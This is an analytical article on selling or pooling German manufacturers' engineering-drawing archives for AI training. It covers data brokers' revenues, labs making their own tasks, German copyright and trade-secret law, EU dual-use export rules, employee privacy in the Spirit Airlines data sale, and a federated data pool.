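OOAK is the closest known parallel to General Data Company. It also has European founders, sells to American labs and licenses private records, typically from companies with 50 to 500 employees. Many Mittelstand firms are that size. OOAK says about 70 organisations have signed up, including law firms, finance firms and scientific research labs. Shao mentions no manufacturers among them.

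OOAK calculated its revenue figure of over $100 million a year from its average monthly revenue over the past two months. That average would need to be only about $8.3 million, so sales over the two months may have been as little as $17 million. This is still remarkable for a company that had three employees in June 2026 and about 30 by the end of November, but two months of sales don't show whether labs will place the same orders next year.

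At that pace, OOAK earns $25 million a quarter. The contracts that Barber and Denain heard about were often worth six or seven figures a quarter, so OOAK would need at least three at the top of that range, or one much larger order. If most of the money comes from one or two labs, OOAK could lose much of its revenue if one of them changed its plans.

The payments to suppliers are just as hard to estimate. If each of the 70 organisations signed one deal within the stated range, OOAK would owe them between $3.5 million and $70 million in total. The business would be extremely profitable at the lower figure and might be losing money at the higher one. A manufacturer would do well to ask a broker what share of its revenue goes to suppliers before agreeing to a fixed fee.

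### Two reported billions

In October 2026 micro1 said it would spend $1 billion over the next 12 months buying and licensing company data. Constantin reports that the bank Citi and the investment firm Hercules Capital are providing the money. Their funding is some evidence that outsiders with money at stake expect demand to last at least a year or two.

The plan is very ambitious for micro1, whose total gross revenue was running at $500 million a year in August, according to an unnamed person cited by TechCrunch. In a September court filing, micro1 said it had completed more than 50 data deals in 45 days, without naming sellers, prices or customers. At that pace, it would make about 400 deals a year and have to spend an average of $2.5 million on each to use up the $1 billion, well above the $1 million at which its highest advertised rate begins.

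micro1's *Enterprise Data Partnership*, a page for recruiting suppliers, gives figures of over $200 million "generated" for more than 100 partner companies. If both numbers are close to their minimums, the average partner earned about $2 million. Either a few very large deals account for most of the money, or the total includes payments that micro1 has promised but not yet made. An owner shouldn't treat $2 million as the going rate.

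Little of this money is likely to reach German factories under the current rules. micro1 gives priority to American companies, then to other Western markets, and requires material in English. It also seeks firms that actively use modern software tools, according to its recruiting page. A family firm with German notes on paper drawings would meet neither the language nor the software criterion.

The other billion-dollar figure dates from September 2025, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Anthropic may never have approved that budget. The year has now ended, but no report has turned up of what the company spent.

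The reported sum still gives a sense of scale, since it would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks at the prices above. If a lab with that budget spent 2% of it on mechanical engineering, the $20 million would buy non-exclusive tasks from 10 to 100 archives. The 2% is a guess, but even a small share would keep a company of General Data's size busy.

Labs spend far more on computing than on tasks. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend around $19 billion on research and development computing in 2026; $1 billion spent on tasks would be about 5% of that. A lab is therefore unlikely to give up useful tasks just to save money, but it may well stop buying them if it can make them itself.

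### How labs could manage without brokers

Some evidence suggests that labs are already making more of their own tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain about "substantially more in-housing" recently. Making tasks in-house saves a lab the supplier's margin and keeps its priorities secret. It also works well when the lab's own staff are the experts, as they are for tasks about AI research. This last advantage is weaker for factory work, because few people at an AI lab have machining experience.

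Suppliers can also assemble a team faster than a lab can hire one. A founder said their main offering is that "they have the guys". Better models weaken this advantage. In September 2026 Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, described GPT-6 Astra building benchmarks, monitoring its own training runs and fixing problems. It put the cost at $100 for two days, compared with $200 to $1,000 a day for a junior engineer, which makes the model 4 to 20 times cheaper. This is a single enthusiastic account, and it covers software work, which differs from checking a faded tolerance on a drawing. But the same kind of agent could write most of the code for a CAD grader.

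A broker gains from this at first, because a task that sells for $200 becomes profitable if the cost of preparing it falls from $300 to $60. But the lab can use the same models, or better ones, and compare the broker's price with its own cost. The price of preparing a task should then fall towards the cost of running a model, and a broker would have to make its money from drawings that the lab can't get elsewhere.

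Google itself bought Spirit Airlines records. Labs also work directly with companies that know a field well. Barber and Denain list Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biology labs, and OpenAI's partnerships with Shopify and Stripe for online shopping. They think it likely that such partners often help create environments or tasks, though the details are not public.

OpenAI is working with Mazda's aerodynamics and crash-safety engineers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI展示员工“副业”硬件成果* (2026), a Chinese news report. The engineers use simulations of airflow and structures to explore new car designs, aiming for a better balance of styling, performance and cost. The report calls this a research collaboration and does not mention Mazda supplying drawings for training.

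The arrangement could still reduce OpenAI's need for archives. A simulation can score any car body a model proposes, even one nobody has drawn, so the model can keep practicing for as long as the lab pays for the computing. Mazda's engineers can also explain why a design that scores well would make a bad car. An archive can do neither, although it covers many things that are hard to simulate, such as which supplier's wire cracks.

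OpenAI is also expanding its work with Chip Ganassi Racing, an American motor-racing team. They are testing whether models can turn 3D scans of parts into editable CAD files and manufacturing drawings when the original design files are missing. The output would be close to what General Data licenses. If the method works, a lab could buy old machine parts, scan them, and get a drawing and a CAD file for each without asking any manufacturer for its archive.

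The scans are a good substitute for the shapes in an archive but a poor one for its tolerances, because a scan shows the size of one part and not the range the designer allowed. If the bearing shaft measures 20.008 mm, it satisfies both k6 and j6, which allows a looser fit, and only the drawing shows which one the designer chose.

OpenAI says in a post that it is teaching its models to support engineering work, beginning with tasks such as preparing drawings. This is better evidence of demand for the skill than anything the brokers have published. The post also has a section called "Help shape AI for engineering and manufacturing", which suggests that OpenAI would like to hear from manufacturers directly.

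Direct deals make the most sense with large companies. Suppose lawyers and engineers cost a lab $50,000 for every contract, whatever its size. That adds 0.5% to the cost of a $10 million deal with a carmaker, but 50% to a $100,000 deal with a nail maker. A broker can use one standard contract for a hundred small firms and offer the lab a single deal. Brokers like General Data should therefore be useful for as long as people have to negotiate the contracts.

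### The brokers' reply and the talk of a bubble

Vouteau answered the sceptics that much of the work starts after a company has signed. At OOAK, software replaces each person's name with a substitute that stays the same across email threads, project tickets and files, so that a model can follow a decision from one to the next. Staff then check for personal details that the software missed. The company that supplied the records can inspect a sample, and it must approve the data before OOAK passes it to a lab.

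A factory archive needs similar treatment. If the drawing, the inspection report and the complaint about one bracket give the customer's name in three spellings, the broker has to recognise that the documents belong together and replace all three spellings with the same invented name. Deleting the names would break the link between the tolerance on the drawing and the complaint, which is the part a lab would most want.

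The interviews support the brokers to some extent. People in the business told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and controlling the quality of their work was hard. One founder said this was what limited the company's revenue. However, models are getting better at much of this work.

There are also many sellers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted more than 35 new companies that build RL environments. Some copy websites for about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. At that price, 200 copies would cost $4 million, a large order for a start-up. But a lab buys each copy only once, so the seller has to keep finding new websites to copy.

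Tasks also become less useful as models improve. An interviewee told Barber and Denain that a lab might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. This makes annualised revenue an unreliable measure for a data broker. A software company can multiply a month of subscriptions by twelve because most of its customers will probably renew, but a broker that does the same with one-off sales assumes that it will find eleven more months' worth of new material and that labs will want it.

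The labs' requirements are also rising. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic and OpenAI now need full replicas of the software that large companies use. Mercor had just bought Deeptune, which builds such replicas, three months after Deeptune raised $43 million. If labs start to want drawing tasks inside a working copy of a design office, with its CAD program, parts lists and order system, a small broker may have to join or supply a larger company.

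The talk of a bubble among brokers is reasonable, because there are many sellers and few large buyers, some of the money comes from outside financing, and most of the impressive figures come from the sellers. But three companies bid for Spirit's records, and one was a lab buying for its own use. SpaceX's AI unit was also weighing purchases from struggling start-ups in September, according to a Bloomberg report mentioned in *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs*.

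Many brokers could fail even if labs keep buying data for years. A lab that can choose among 35 suppliers will probably keep the few whose tasks work and drive down the prices of the rest. Demand is also uneven. Palazzolo's *General Catalyst Backs Coding Data Startup Proximal As It Reaches Revenue Milestone* describes labs' appetite for data as insatiable but singles out lucrative areas like software engineering. A boom in code and office records is only weak evidence that a lab will still want drawings of flanges in 2028, especially if the skills a model learns from drawings of one part transfer well to others.

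### What protects General Data Company

micro1 only takes material in English, so for now it does not take German drawings. That could change quickly, because micro1 already says it may rewrite some data sets synthetically, and a model could translate them at the same time with little extra work.

Old file formats will remain an obstacle somewhat longer, but coding agents can increasingly write converters for them, and the tests with Chip Ganassi Racing target parts that have no usable file. A converter cannot recover a dimension that nobody wrote down, though a broker who visits the firm might still be able to ask the foreman for it.

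Personal access to the owners is the best protection, and better models do little to weaken it. OOAK is probably the most serious competitor here, because it is based in Europe and already knows how to license records from companies of this size.

Access to archives also limits how fast the business can grow. If a small team signs one manufacturer a month and each archive yields 1,000 tasks, a year's work would bring in $2.4 million to $24 million from each lab that buys all the tasks without exclusive rights. That would be a good income for a small company, provided the tasks are still hard enough for the labs' models by the time they are ready.

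How well the company's access to drawings protects it from rivals also depends on its contracts with the manufacturers, which are not public. If the contracts are exclusive, a rival has to find other manufacturers. Otherwise, General Data Company has already done the hard work of persuading the owner to license the drawings, and OOAK could ask for the same ones soon afterward.

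## Who has the right to license an old engineering drawing

A firm that has kept a drawing for fifty years does not necessarily have the right to license it. Somebody else may hold the copyright, a customer may have supplied the drawing in confidence, or export rules may restrict sending it to San Francisco. Suppose a family-owned pump maker wants to license its archive, which includes these three drawings:

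- a steel flange that one of its own employees drew in 1975
- a bracket that a carmaker drew in 1988 and sent to the firm, which made the part
- a titanium impeller, the spinning part of a pump, that the firm designed in 1996 for the chemical industry and that could also help somebody make chemical weapons.

The firm can probably license the flange drawing. It should not license the bracket drawing without the carmaker's permission, and it has to check the export rules before the impeller drawing leaves the European Union.

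### The flange and the employee who drew it

Section 2 of Germany's *Act on Copyright and Related Rights* (1965; official Federal Ministry of Justice translation, with amendments up to June 2021) lists technical drawings among the works that copyright can protect, but requires a work to be the author's own intellectual creation. A draughtsman who draws a flange in the usual views, with the usual symbols, has few choices to make, so the drawing may not qualify. An exploded view of a whole pump is more likely to qualify, because the draughtsman had to choose the angle, the spacing and what to leave out.

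Even if the drawing qualifies, copyright protects the depiction, not the flange. Teaching slides on Bildungsportal Sachsen list technical drawings among protected works but exclude ideas and information. According to a law script from Universität Greifswald (2026), patents protect technical inventions, while copyright protects creations that are not technical. A patent on the flange would have expired long ago, since patents last 20 years at most. Copyright therefore doesn't prevent anyone with lawful access to the drawing from using its dimensions to build a new CAD file.

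A broker that gives labs only new CAD files and newly drawn sheets should have little trouble with copyright. Selling the original scan, whose stains and odd layout make it good practice material, is more likely to cause trouble because the scan copies the depiction as well as the technical content.

The firm needs rights for the scan from the person who made the drawing. Under section 7, the author is whoever created the work, here the draughtsman rather than the company. Copyright lasts until 70 years after the author's death. Heirs can inherit it, but section 29 prohibits its sale, so the firm can only hold rights of use. Section 43 applies the same rules to employees unless the terms or nature of the job lead to a different result.

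If a 1975 employment contract doesn't mention copyright, Section 31(5) limits the firm's rights to the purpose both sides had in mind, which was presumably to make and sell pumps. That purpose covers training an AI model only if it is read broadly.

Nor could a contract from 1975 have solved the problem by covering every future use. Until the end of 2007, German law did not let authors grant rights for types of use that were still unknown, as Lengenfe, in *Update 137l*, explains. Parliament then added section 137l, mainly so that publishers could put older works online without a new contract for each one. According to *Verträge über unbekannte Nutzungsarten nach dem Zweiten Korb* (2008), the rule applies to contracts from 1966 onwards. For the flange, it would work like this:

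1. The draughtsman must have granted the firm all essential rights of use between 1 January 1966 and 1 January 2008, exclusively and without limits of time or place.
2. If so, the firm also gets the rights for uses that were unknown at the time, unless the draughtsman objects.
3. The firm can send a notice of the new use to the draughtsman's last known address. The right to object ends three months later.
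4. The draughtsman can claim separate, fair payment for the new use, but only through a collecting society, an organisation that manages rights for many authors. If the firm has transferred its rights to another company, that company owes the money.

The first step, showing that the firm was granted all essential rights, is the doubtful one. A publisher's contract may well have granted them expressly, but a small pump maker would have to argue that the job itself implied the grant. It is also unsettled whether AI training counts as a separate type of use. If it doesn't, the firm's rights again depend on the purpose of the 1975 contract.

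Section 31a covers newer drawings. A designer can grant rights for uses not yet known, but only in writing, and can revoke them until three months after the firm sends notice of the new use. Section 32c again entitles the designer to separate payment. A firm that has used careful employment contracts since 2008 may therefore have clearer rights to its recent drawings than to its old ones.

Under section 35, even a firm with exclusive rights needs the author's consent to grant further rights to a broker, unless the firm and the author have agreed otherwise. The author may not refuse in bad faith. If the author was an employee, a court might well find that taking the job implied consent.

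Section 44b may let a lab avoid some of these questions. It allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis that looks for patterns), unless the rightholder has reserved this use. Lawyers disagree about how far this covers AI training. The exception permits only copying, and users must delete copies they no longer need, so it is a weak basis for a broker that sells the copies. American copyright law governs copies that a lab makes in California.

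Licensing the flange drawing carries little risk in practice. A retired draughtsman would have to hear about the licence, show that the drawing was original enough for copyright, and claim a share of the proceeds from a task that might sell for a few hundred dollars. The firm could avoid most of the uncertainty by getting written permission from its surviving designers.

### The bracket and the carmaker's secrets

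The pump maker owns its paper copy of the bracket drawing, but that does not include the copyright. At most, it has the right to use the drawing to make brackets. Trade-secret law is the bigger obstacle because it protects the information in the drawing as well as the depiction.

The Bundestag's *Gesetz zum Schutz von Geschäftsgeheimnissen* (2019), or Trade Secrets Act, took effect on 26 April 2019 and implements an EU directive. Under section 2, information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions:

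- People who normally deal with such information don't generally know it and can't readily get it, and it has economic value for that reason.
- Its lawful holder takes appropriate steps to keep it secret.
- There is a legitimate interest in keeping it secret.

Under the first condition, as Germany's Federal Administrative Court (BVerwG) quotes it, information can be secret either as a whole or in the exact arrangement of its parts. Every dimension on the bracket may be ordinary, but the drawing can still be a secret because nobody outside the two firms knows the combination.

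On the other hand, the bracket has been on the road since 1988. Section 3 generally allows people to take apart and measure a product that is on the market, so the bracket's shape may no longer be secret. Its tolerances may still be secret, since measuring a bracket doesn't reveal them, but even they may have lost their value if nobody has made that car or its spare parts for twenty years. Some old customer drawings are probably no longer trade secrets, but the supplier often can't tell which.

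The requirement to take appropriate steps is newer. *Zur Angemessenheit der Geheimhaltungsmaßnahmen nach § 2 Nr. 1 lit. b) GeschGehG* (Müller, 2022) calls it one of the most important changes from the earlier law. According to Deloitte, anyone who sues over a trade secret must now prove that they made reasonable efforts to protect it. A carmaker that sent its drawings to forty suppliers without any conditions would have a weak case.

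But most drawings come with conditions. Many have a printed notice, along the lines of the international standard ISO 16016, that forbids the recipient to copy the document, pass it on or reveal its contents without express permission. Such a notice helps the carmaker show that it tried to keep the drawing secret and makes it hard for a supplier to claim it didn't know, though the notice isn't a contract in itself. If a drawing has no notice, the carmaker's purchasing terms may still impose the same restriction. Those terms can bind the supplier even if the drawing no longer counts as a trade secret, so somebody has to find the 1988 contract and check how long its confidentiality clause lasts.

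Section 4 forbids anyone to use or disclose a trade secret in breach of a duty to keep it confidential or limit its use. Section 23 makes it a crime to breach such a duty by deliberately disclosing secret technical documents entrusted by another business, for one's own gain or to help a competitor. The penalty is up to two years in prison or a fine. A supplier is more likely to face a civil claim than a prosecution, and losing the carmaker as a customer may harm it more than either.

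The broker and the lab are at risk too. Section 4 also covers a company that received the secret from someone else, if the company knows or ought to know that this person had no right to disclose it. The test applies both when the company receives the secret and when it uses it. A lab that bought the bracket task in good faith could therefore have to stop using the task after getting a letter from the carmaker's lawyers.

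Redrawing the bracket on a neutral sheet without the carmaker's name might deal with copyright, but the new sheet would still contain the same secret dimensions and tolerances. WIPO (2024), the UN agency for intellectual property, notes that the Act's ban on unauthorised copying also covers files from which someone could deduce a secret. A training task based on the bracket could easily be such a file.

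Ownership is less clear when both firms worked on a part. The carmaker may have sent a sketch and a list of loads, and the pump maker's engineers may have worked out the rest. The pump maker then has a stronger claim to the drawing, but the sketch and the loads may still be confidential. If the contract doesn't settle this, the only safe course is to ask the carmaker. It may refuse, or it may prefer to deal with a lab itself, as Mazda already does with OpenAI.

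### Keeping a drawing secret after licensing it

The pump maker can license its own secrets without losing legal protection for them. WIPO explains that Section 3 permits disclosure by contract. A drawing that a broker and one lab hold in confidence is still not generally known. But the firm needs to be able to prove later that it took appropriate steps to keep the drawing secret. It should know who has copies, limit how they are used, and require the broker to impose the same limits on its customers.

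Tracing a copied design becomes harder with every sale of the drawing. If the broker sells the flange drawing to five labs and each gives twenty people access, a hundred people can open the file. If a competitor then produces the same flange, the pump maker may have no way to show where the competitor got the design.

A design can also leak through a model trained on it. Language models can reproduce parts of their training data, as Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate large amounts of text and searched it for likely copies. They found hundreds of passages that matched the training data word for word, including people's contact details.

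The Munich Regional Court dealt with the same problem in November 2025, when it ruled against OpenAI in a case that GEMA, the German music-rights society, had brought over song lyrics. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that this counted as copying. The comparison with drawings is limited, because popular lyrics appear on the web many times, while the flange drawing would appear once. The case was also about copyright, not trade secrets.

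How likely a model is to reveal a design depends on how the lab uses the drawing:

- **Training on the raw file** is the riskiest. The model practises predicting the contents of the file, including every dimension, and may later repeat them.
- **Rebuilding a part from its drawing** is much safer with reinforcement learning. The model gets the drawing as part of the problem, so what it mostly learns is how to turn a drawing into a CAD file. Somebody who wanted to get the flange out of the model would probably need to show it the drawing first.
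- **Designing a part from a written request** is riskier if the grader rewards similarity to the original. Suppose the request is for a flange for a certain pressure and pipe size. After enough practice, the model may produce the pump maker's flange for anyone who makes a similar request. A grader that checks the pressure and the fit gives the model less reason to copy.

An owner should therefore ask for a contract that limits the lab to particular kinds of training. It could also ask for a test of whether the model memorises drawings. The broker might change one unimportant dimension on a drawing to an unusual value, such as 37.43 mm, before the lab trains on it. If the trained model later gives that value more often than a copy not trained on the drawing, it has memorised the drawing. A negative result would be only weak evidence that it hasn't, since a different question might still produce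 the number.

Neither measure protects the knowledge a lab would value most. A lab that pays for the nail maker's records presumably wants its model to warn customers about the wire that cracks. The nail maker's competitors can then get the same warning through the model's intended use, and once anyone can do so, it is no longer a secret. A firm should license such knowledge only if the fee is worth more than the advantage it gives up.

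### The impeller and export control

The pump maker designed the impeller itself and can deal with the designer's copyright as it would for the flange. But a pump that safely moves aggressive chemicals could also be used in a chemical weapons plant. The EU calls goods with both civilian and military uses "dual-use" and controls their export under Regulation 2021/821.

The regulation covers technical data as well as goods. Under Article 2, sending controlled technology electronically outside the EU's customs territory is an export, and so is making it available electronically to somebody there. Emailing the impeller drawing to San Francisco is therefore an export, as is giving an engineer there a login to a server in Stuttgart, even if the file stays on that server. The exporter is whoever decides to send the data or make it available. That may well be the pump maker, so it can't assume that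 the broker will handle compliance.

Whether the drawing needs an authorisation depends on Annex I, a list of controlled goods and technology. Entry 2B350 includes impellers for pumps without shaft seals if the pump can move more than 0.6 m³ per hour and every surface that touches the chemical is made of certain resistant materials, such as titanium. If the firm's pump has no shaft seal and moves 3 m³ per hour, its titanium impeller is on the list, and a drawing with the dimensions and tolerances needed to make it is probably controlled too. The same impeller in ordinary stainless steel would not be on the list.

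A broker therefore can't clear an archive by looking at shapes, because the answer may depend on one word in the title block and a flow rate given only in the sales catalogue. There is an exception for information already in the public domain, but an unpublished drawing from 1996 needs the same check against the current list as a new one.

Export control may be less of a burden if the customer is American, because a general EU authorisation, EU001, covers most listed items going to the United States and a few other countries. The firm would have to register with BAFA, the German export control office, and keep records, but it would usually not need an individual licence. It can't rely on EU001 if it knows that the data may contribute to chemical weapons.

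Drawings of parts specially designed for military use come under the German Export List, and the firm generally needs a licence even to send them to the United States. Drawings on neither list can also need a licence, for example if BAFA tells the firm that they may be meant for a weapons programme.

It is less clear how these rules apply to a trained model. A lab could lawfully receive the impeller drawing, train on it, and offer the model to customers in a hundred countries. If the model has learned only how to read drawings, nobody has exported the impeller's design. But if it can reproduce the complete design for a customer, the lab may have a serious problem, and American export law would also apply. The simplest precaution is to leave controlled drawings out of the archive, since a model can learn the notation just as well from drawings of uncontrolled parts, such as flanges.

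### Names in the title block and the Spirit Airlines dispute

The flange drawing's title block may show who drew and checked it, often with a signature. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats such names as personal data if the people are alive. Initials also count if someone can still identify the person. A draughtsman who was 30 in 1975 would be about 81 now, so the firm can't assume that everyone named in its archive has died.

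To share the names, the firm would need a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the employee's, and a permitted way to transfer personal data to the United States. Removing the names is far easier. They aren't needed to train a model, and the GDPR requires firms to limit personal data to what they need.

A draughtsman could in theory object under copyright law if the firm removed the name from a drawing. Section 13 of the German Copyright Act, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, gives authors the right to be identified, and section 39 forbids a licensee to change the author's designation without agreement. Such an objection is unlikely in practice, but the draughtsman's written permission could cover this too.

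Names in title blocks are a minor issue compared with those in the records that would make the drawings more useful. An inspection report may show which employee passed a faulty batch, and a complaint may show whom the customer blamed. The sale of Spirit Airlines' internal data to Google for $10 million led to a dispute over such records.

The airline's flight attendants learned of the sale late, when members and staff of their union, the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, found the plan in the bankruptcy filings, according to CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*. The union then objected in court. It argued, in a filing that Fortune (2026) quotes, that the privacy safeguards were designed for customers while most of the data was about employees. It also argued that removing identities would not necessarily remove confidential matters such as disciplinary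 letters, training gaps and leave requests, according to AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit’s Data to Google*.

The method was also in dispute. Under the agreement of 14 August, Google would choose and pay the company that removed the identities, and that company had to preserve the links between records, according to The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data*. The union warned that somebody could use those links to identify individuals or small groups, ch-aviation (2026) reports. For example, a former colleague could probably name "Employee 4127" from linked records of a knee injury in March, a move to another base in June and a complaint about a particular flight in July.

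Law360's *Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection* reports that experts said the case raised new legal questions. The judge never had to rule on the union's objection, because the union withdrew it on 9 November. Other unions also dropped theirs, according to Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google*. Smalley reports that Google had agreed to leave out health data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. An independent assessor, chosen with the union's help, would review the rest, and Google promised not to try to identify anyone. The judge approved the sale on 17 November and found that the procedures complied with data protection law.

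Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy start-up Cloaked, told Smalley that the sale still endangers employees, because someone always finds a way to connect the data once others copy or breach it. Bhatnagar sells privacy products, but his worry is reasonable. It applies even more to a family firm with eighty employees, where "the inspector on the night shift in 1994" may describe only one person.

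The union won these terms even though American law gave it little support. The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa thinks employers should get workers' express consent before selling their data but notes that no federal law bans such sales, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs*. In the same article, the lawyer Greg Ewing calls this kind of data "legally radioactive". German employees have stronger protection because the GDPR applies whether or not a union objects. A German firm that wants to license complaints and inspection reports should therefore expect to do at least as much as Google agreed to, and should tell its staff before they find out.

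### Sorting the archive

A firm with 100,000 drawings can't ask a lawyer about each one, so it has to sort most of them by software. The title block usually names the drawing's owner, so a program can set aside every sheet with another company's name. If 30,000 of the drawings belong to customers and the program misses 2% of them, the broker would receive 600 drawings that the firm had no right to share.

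Layout could help catch some of these. Mehdi's results suggest that a sheet in the carmaker's style would stand out even if its title block was illegible. Layout would not reveal a customer's part that the pump maker had redrawn on its own paper. To find those, the firm would have to compare part numbers with its old order books, if it still has them.

A broker will probably ask the firm to guarantee that it has the right to license everything it hands over. This clause is normal, but it puts the risk on the family firm, which may have no lawyer. The deal would be a bad one if the firm earned $100,000 from the archive but lost a carmaker that brings in $2 million a year. The owner should try to cap the firm's liability at the fee and ask the broker to help sort the drawings.

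There appears to be no public description of how General Data Company checks who owns a drawing, whether a customer has to agree, or whether the export rules apply. There is also no evidence that the company or any of its suppliers has broken these rules. The company may well do all these checks and see no reason to publish them. A manufacturer can ask to see the procedure before signing. A lab also has good reason to ask, because it might have to stop using a task that came from someone else's trade secret.

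The safest drawings to license first are those of products the firm designed itself and sold under its own name, such as the standard pumps in its catalogue. The firm still has to check export restrictions and the title block, but no carmaker is likely to claim these drawings. A supplier that has spent forty years making parts to other companies' drawings may have very few such drawings, even if its archive is large.

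## Whether German manufacturers should pool their data instead of selling it

A firm that knows which drawings it may license still has to decide whether an American lab is the best place for them. Two German ministries outlined an alternative on 19 October 2026, when they signed a declaration of intent with Nvidia at an investment summit in Berlin.

### What the declaration with Nvidia promises

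Germany's economy and research ministries want to work with Nvidia to develop models for "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots, machines and cars. They plan to build on the country's industrial data, manufacturing skill and engineering, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Bundesregierung unterzeichnet Absichtserklärung mit Nvidia*. The government intends Plattform Industrie 4.0, an existing network of policymakers, companies, researchers and trade groups, to focus entirely on industrial AI and be open to every company. Nvidia is to expand its work with German partners so that the Mittelstand benefits.

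These commitments are loose. A declaration of intent normally creates no enforceable duties, and EconoTimes' *German Ministries Sign NVIDIA Declaration to Develop Industrial AI Models* (2026) notes that the public announcements gave no budget or timetable. According to *Bericht* (2026), a news report from shortly before the signing, the government planned to invest a sum in the hundreds of millions. Split among 10,000 firms, €100 million would come to €10,000 each, which might pay for some scanning but little else.

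At the summit, Chancellor Merz appealed to the Mittelstand to let AI use its data, according to 张 in *英伟达百亿美元投资落子德国*. A firm could do this by giving a model a drawing to get an answer about it, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, or by letting a developer train on the drawing, after which the model may keep some of what it learned. An owner could agree to the first use and refuse the second.

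Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called manufacturing data and expertise a natural resource that "belongs to the nation" and told Germans not to export their knowledge (McHugh, 2026, *Nvidia CEO urges German manufacturers to adopt AI*). But a pump maker owns its drawings, and it can't pay wages with a benefit to the nation. Huang's advice also suits Nvidia, which sells the chips that Germany would need to train its own models.

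Nvidia plans to invest in four German start-ups as part of a commitment of nearly $10 billion across Europe. EconoTimes reports that Nvidia did not disclose how much it will invest in them. Agile Robots makes robots for factories and other settings. The others work on hospital software (Avelios Medical), AI-generated video and audio (Mirelo) and satellites (Reflex Aerospace). These investments give a nail maker no particular reason to share its drawings, though they may be good for German technology.

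Old drawings may not be what the initiative needs most. A robot that presses a shaft into a bearing learns from camera images, force readings and simulated attempts. The k6 tolerance on a drawing specifies a tight fit but not how much force to apply. A firm with modern, sensor-equipped machines could therefore contribute more than one with ninety years of paper drawings.

### Open models and closed pools

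The ministries want to focus particularly on specialised open models, which the government plans to base on Nvidia's Nemotron and Cosmos models. Such models are a good way to spread skills that German firms lack, but they offer little protection for knowledge that only German firms have. "Open" usually means that anyone can download the model, so if German pump makers contributed their data to one, a pump maker in any other country could use the result for free. For an owner who fears foreign competition, this could be worse than licensing the data to a single lab.

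A closed pool would protect manufacturers' data better than selling it, because only members could use the model. In 2025, Siemens announced a data alliance with several machine builders, including Grob and Trumpf. The machine builders were to contribute anonymised data from machine tools, which Siemens would use to develop industrial AI models. The announcement described a plan, so it isn't evidence that such a pool works. Siemens also sells industrial software, and contributors should ask whether they would pay less for the resulting tools than firms that contributed nothing.

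Members don't have to put their files in one place. In federated learning, each firm trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model's weights. A coordinator averages the changes, usually in proportion to how much data each firm has, and sends everyone the new version. Suppose three firms with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 drawings propose changing one weight by +0.2, -0.1 and +0.3. The average is

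0.1 × 0.2 - 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.17

The drawings stay where they are, although the changes to the model can reveal something about them. The method protects the files much better than the know-how, because every member receives a model trained on all three archives.

A pool also has to stop its members from waiting for each other to contribute. Suppose 20 firms join, and each spends €60,000 to clean up its archive. Each archive improves the tools of the other 19 members, which is worth €10,000 to each of them, or €190,000 in total. The group gains more than the cleaning costs, but the firm that did it gains nothing from its own archive, because it already had the knowledge. If firms can use the model without contributing, each will prefer to let the others pay.

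If the pool gave access only to contributors, it would need to test what each archive adds, much as OOAK does before it recommends records to a lab. Otherwise, a firm could submit forty sizes of the same flange and withhold its more interesting drawings.

Choosing members is harder still. Pump makers' drawings are probably most useful to other pump makers, but pump makers also have the most to lose by sharing with each other. A pool of pump, gearbox and compressor makers would be less threatening to its members, and they might still learn from each other's bearing fits.

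### What a family firm can do with its archive

The table compares four choices for the pump maker.

| Choice | Money | Control | Effort | Risk of training a competitor's tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License through a broker | A fee, perhaps $50,000 to $1 million if OOAK's range applies | Contract limits on the files, little control over what a model has learned | Checking rights and sorting; the broker may do the scanning | Real, since competitors can use the lab's model |
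| Join a pool | Probably better tools rather than a fee | Shared with the other members | Sorting, cleaning and agreeing on rules | High if members compete or the model is open |
| Use the archive only for its own tools | Saved working time | Nearly complete | Scanning, indexing and upkeep | Very low |
| Do nothing | None | Complete, for as long as the archive survives | None | None from its own drawings |

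The fee in the first row comes from a broker that mostly handles other kinds of records, so the pump maker shouldn't budget for that fee until it has an offer. The pool is the least certain choice. The ministries' announcement, as reported, mentions no payment for data, and a small firm could spend a year preparing files for a model that turns out to be no better than the one it already rents.

The value of using the archive in-house is easier to estimate. Suppose the pump maker has ten designers whose time costs €60 an hour, and a tool that finds similar old parts saves each of them an hour of redrawing a week, 45 weeks a year. The firm would save €27,000 a year. If scanning and indexing cost €40,000 and the tool costs €5,000 a year to run, it pays for itself in a little under two years. With only two designers, the saving would be €5,400 a year, barely more than the running cost. A very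 small firm may therefore have a better reason to license its archive than a larger one.

A firm can use this kind of tool without training a model, because software can find the relevant drawings and give them to an existing model along with the designer's question. Firms with good production records could try more ambitious uses. EconoTimes reports that Siemens is testing AI applications linked to Nvidia at its Erlangen factory, and that the company estimates digital simulation could cut the engineering work of preparing new circuit boards for production by up to 85%. A pump maker with paper drawings would be much less prepared for such a project.

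The firm also has to decide where to run the model. McHugh mentions the worry that American authorities could use subpoenas or warrants to get data from servers that US companies own, even if the servers are in Europe. Deutsche Telekom (2025) announced an AI data centre with up to 10,000 Nvidia processors, due to open in early 2026. It said that firms, including small and medium-sized ones, could book computing power there and develop models with their own data. A German operator reduces the legal worry, but searching one firm's drawings would need only a tiny part of such a centre, and a computer in the firm's own office might be enough.

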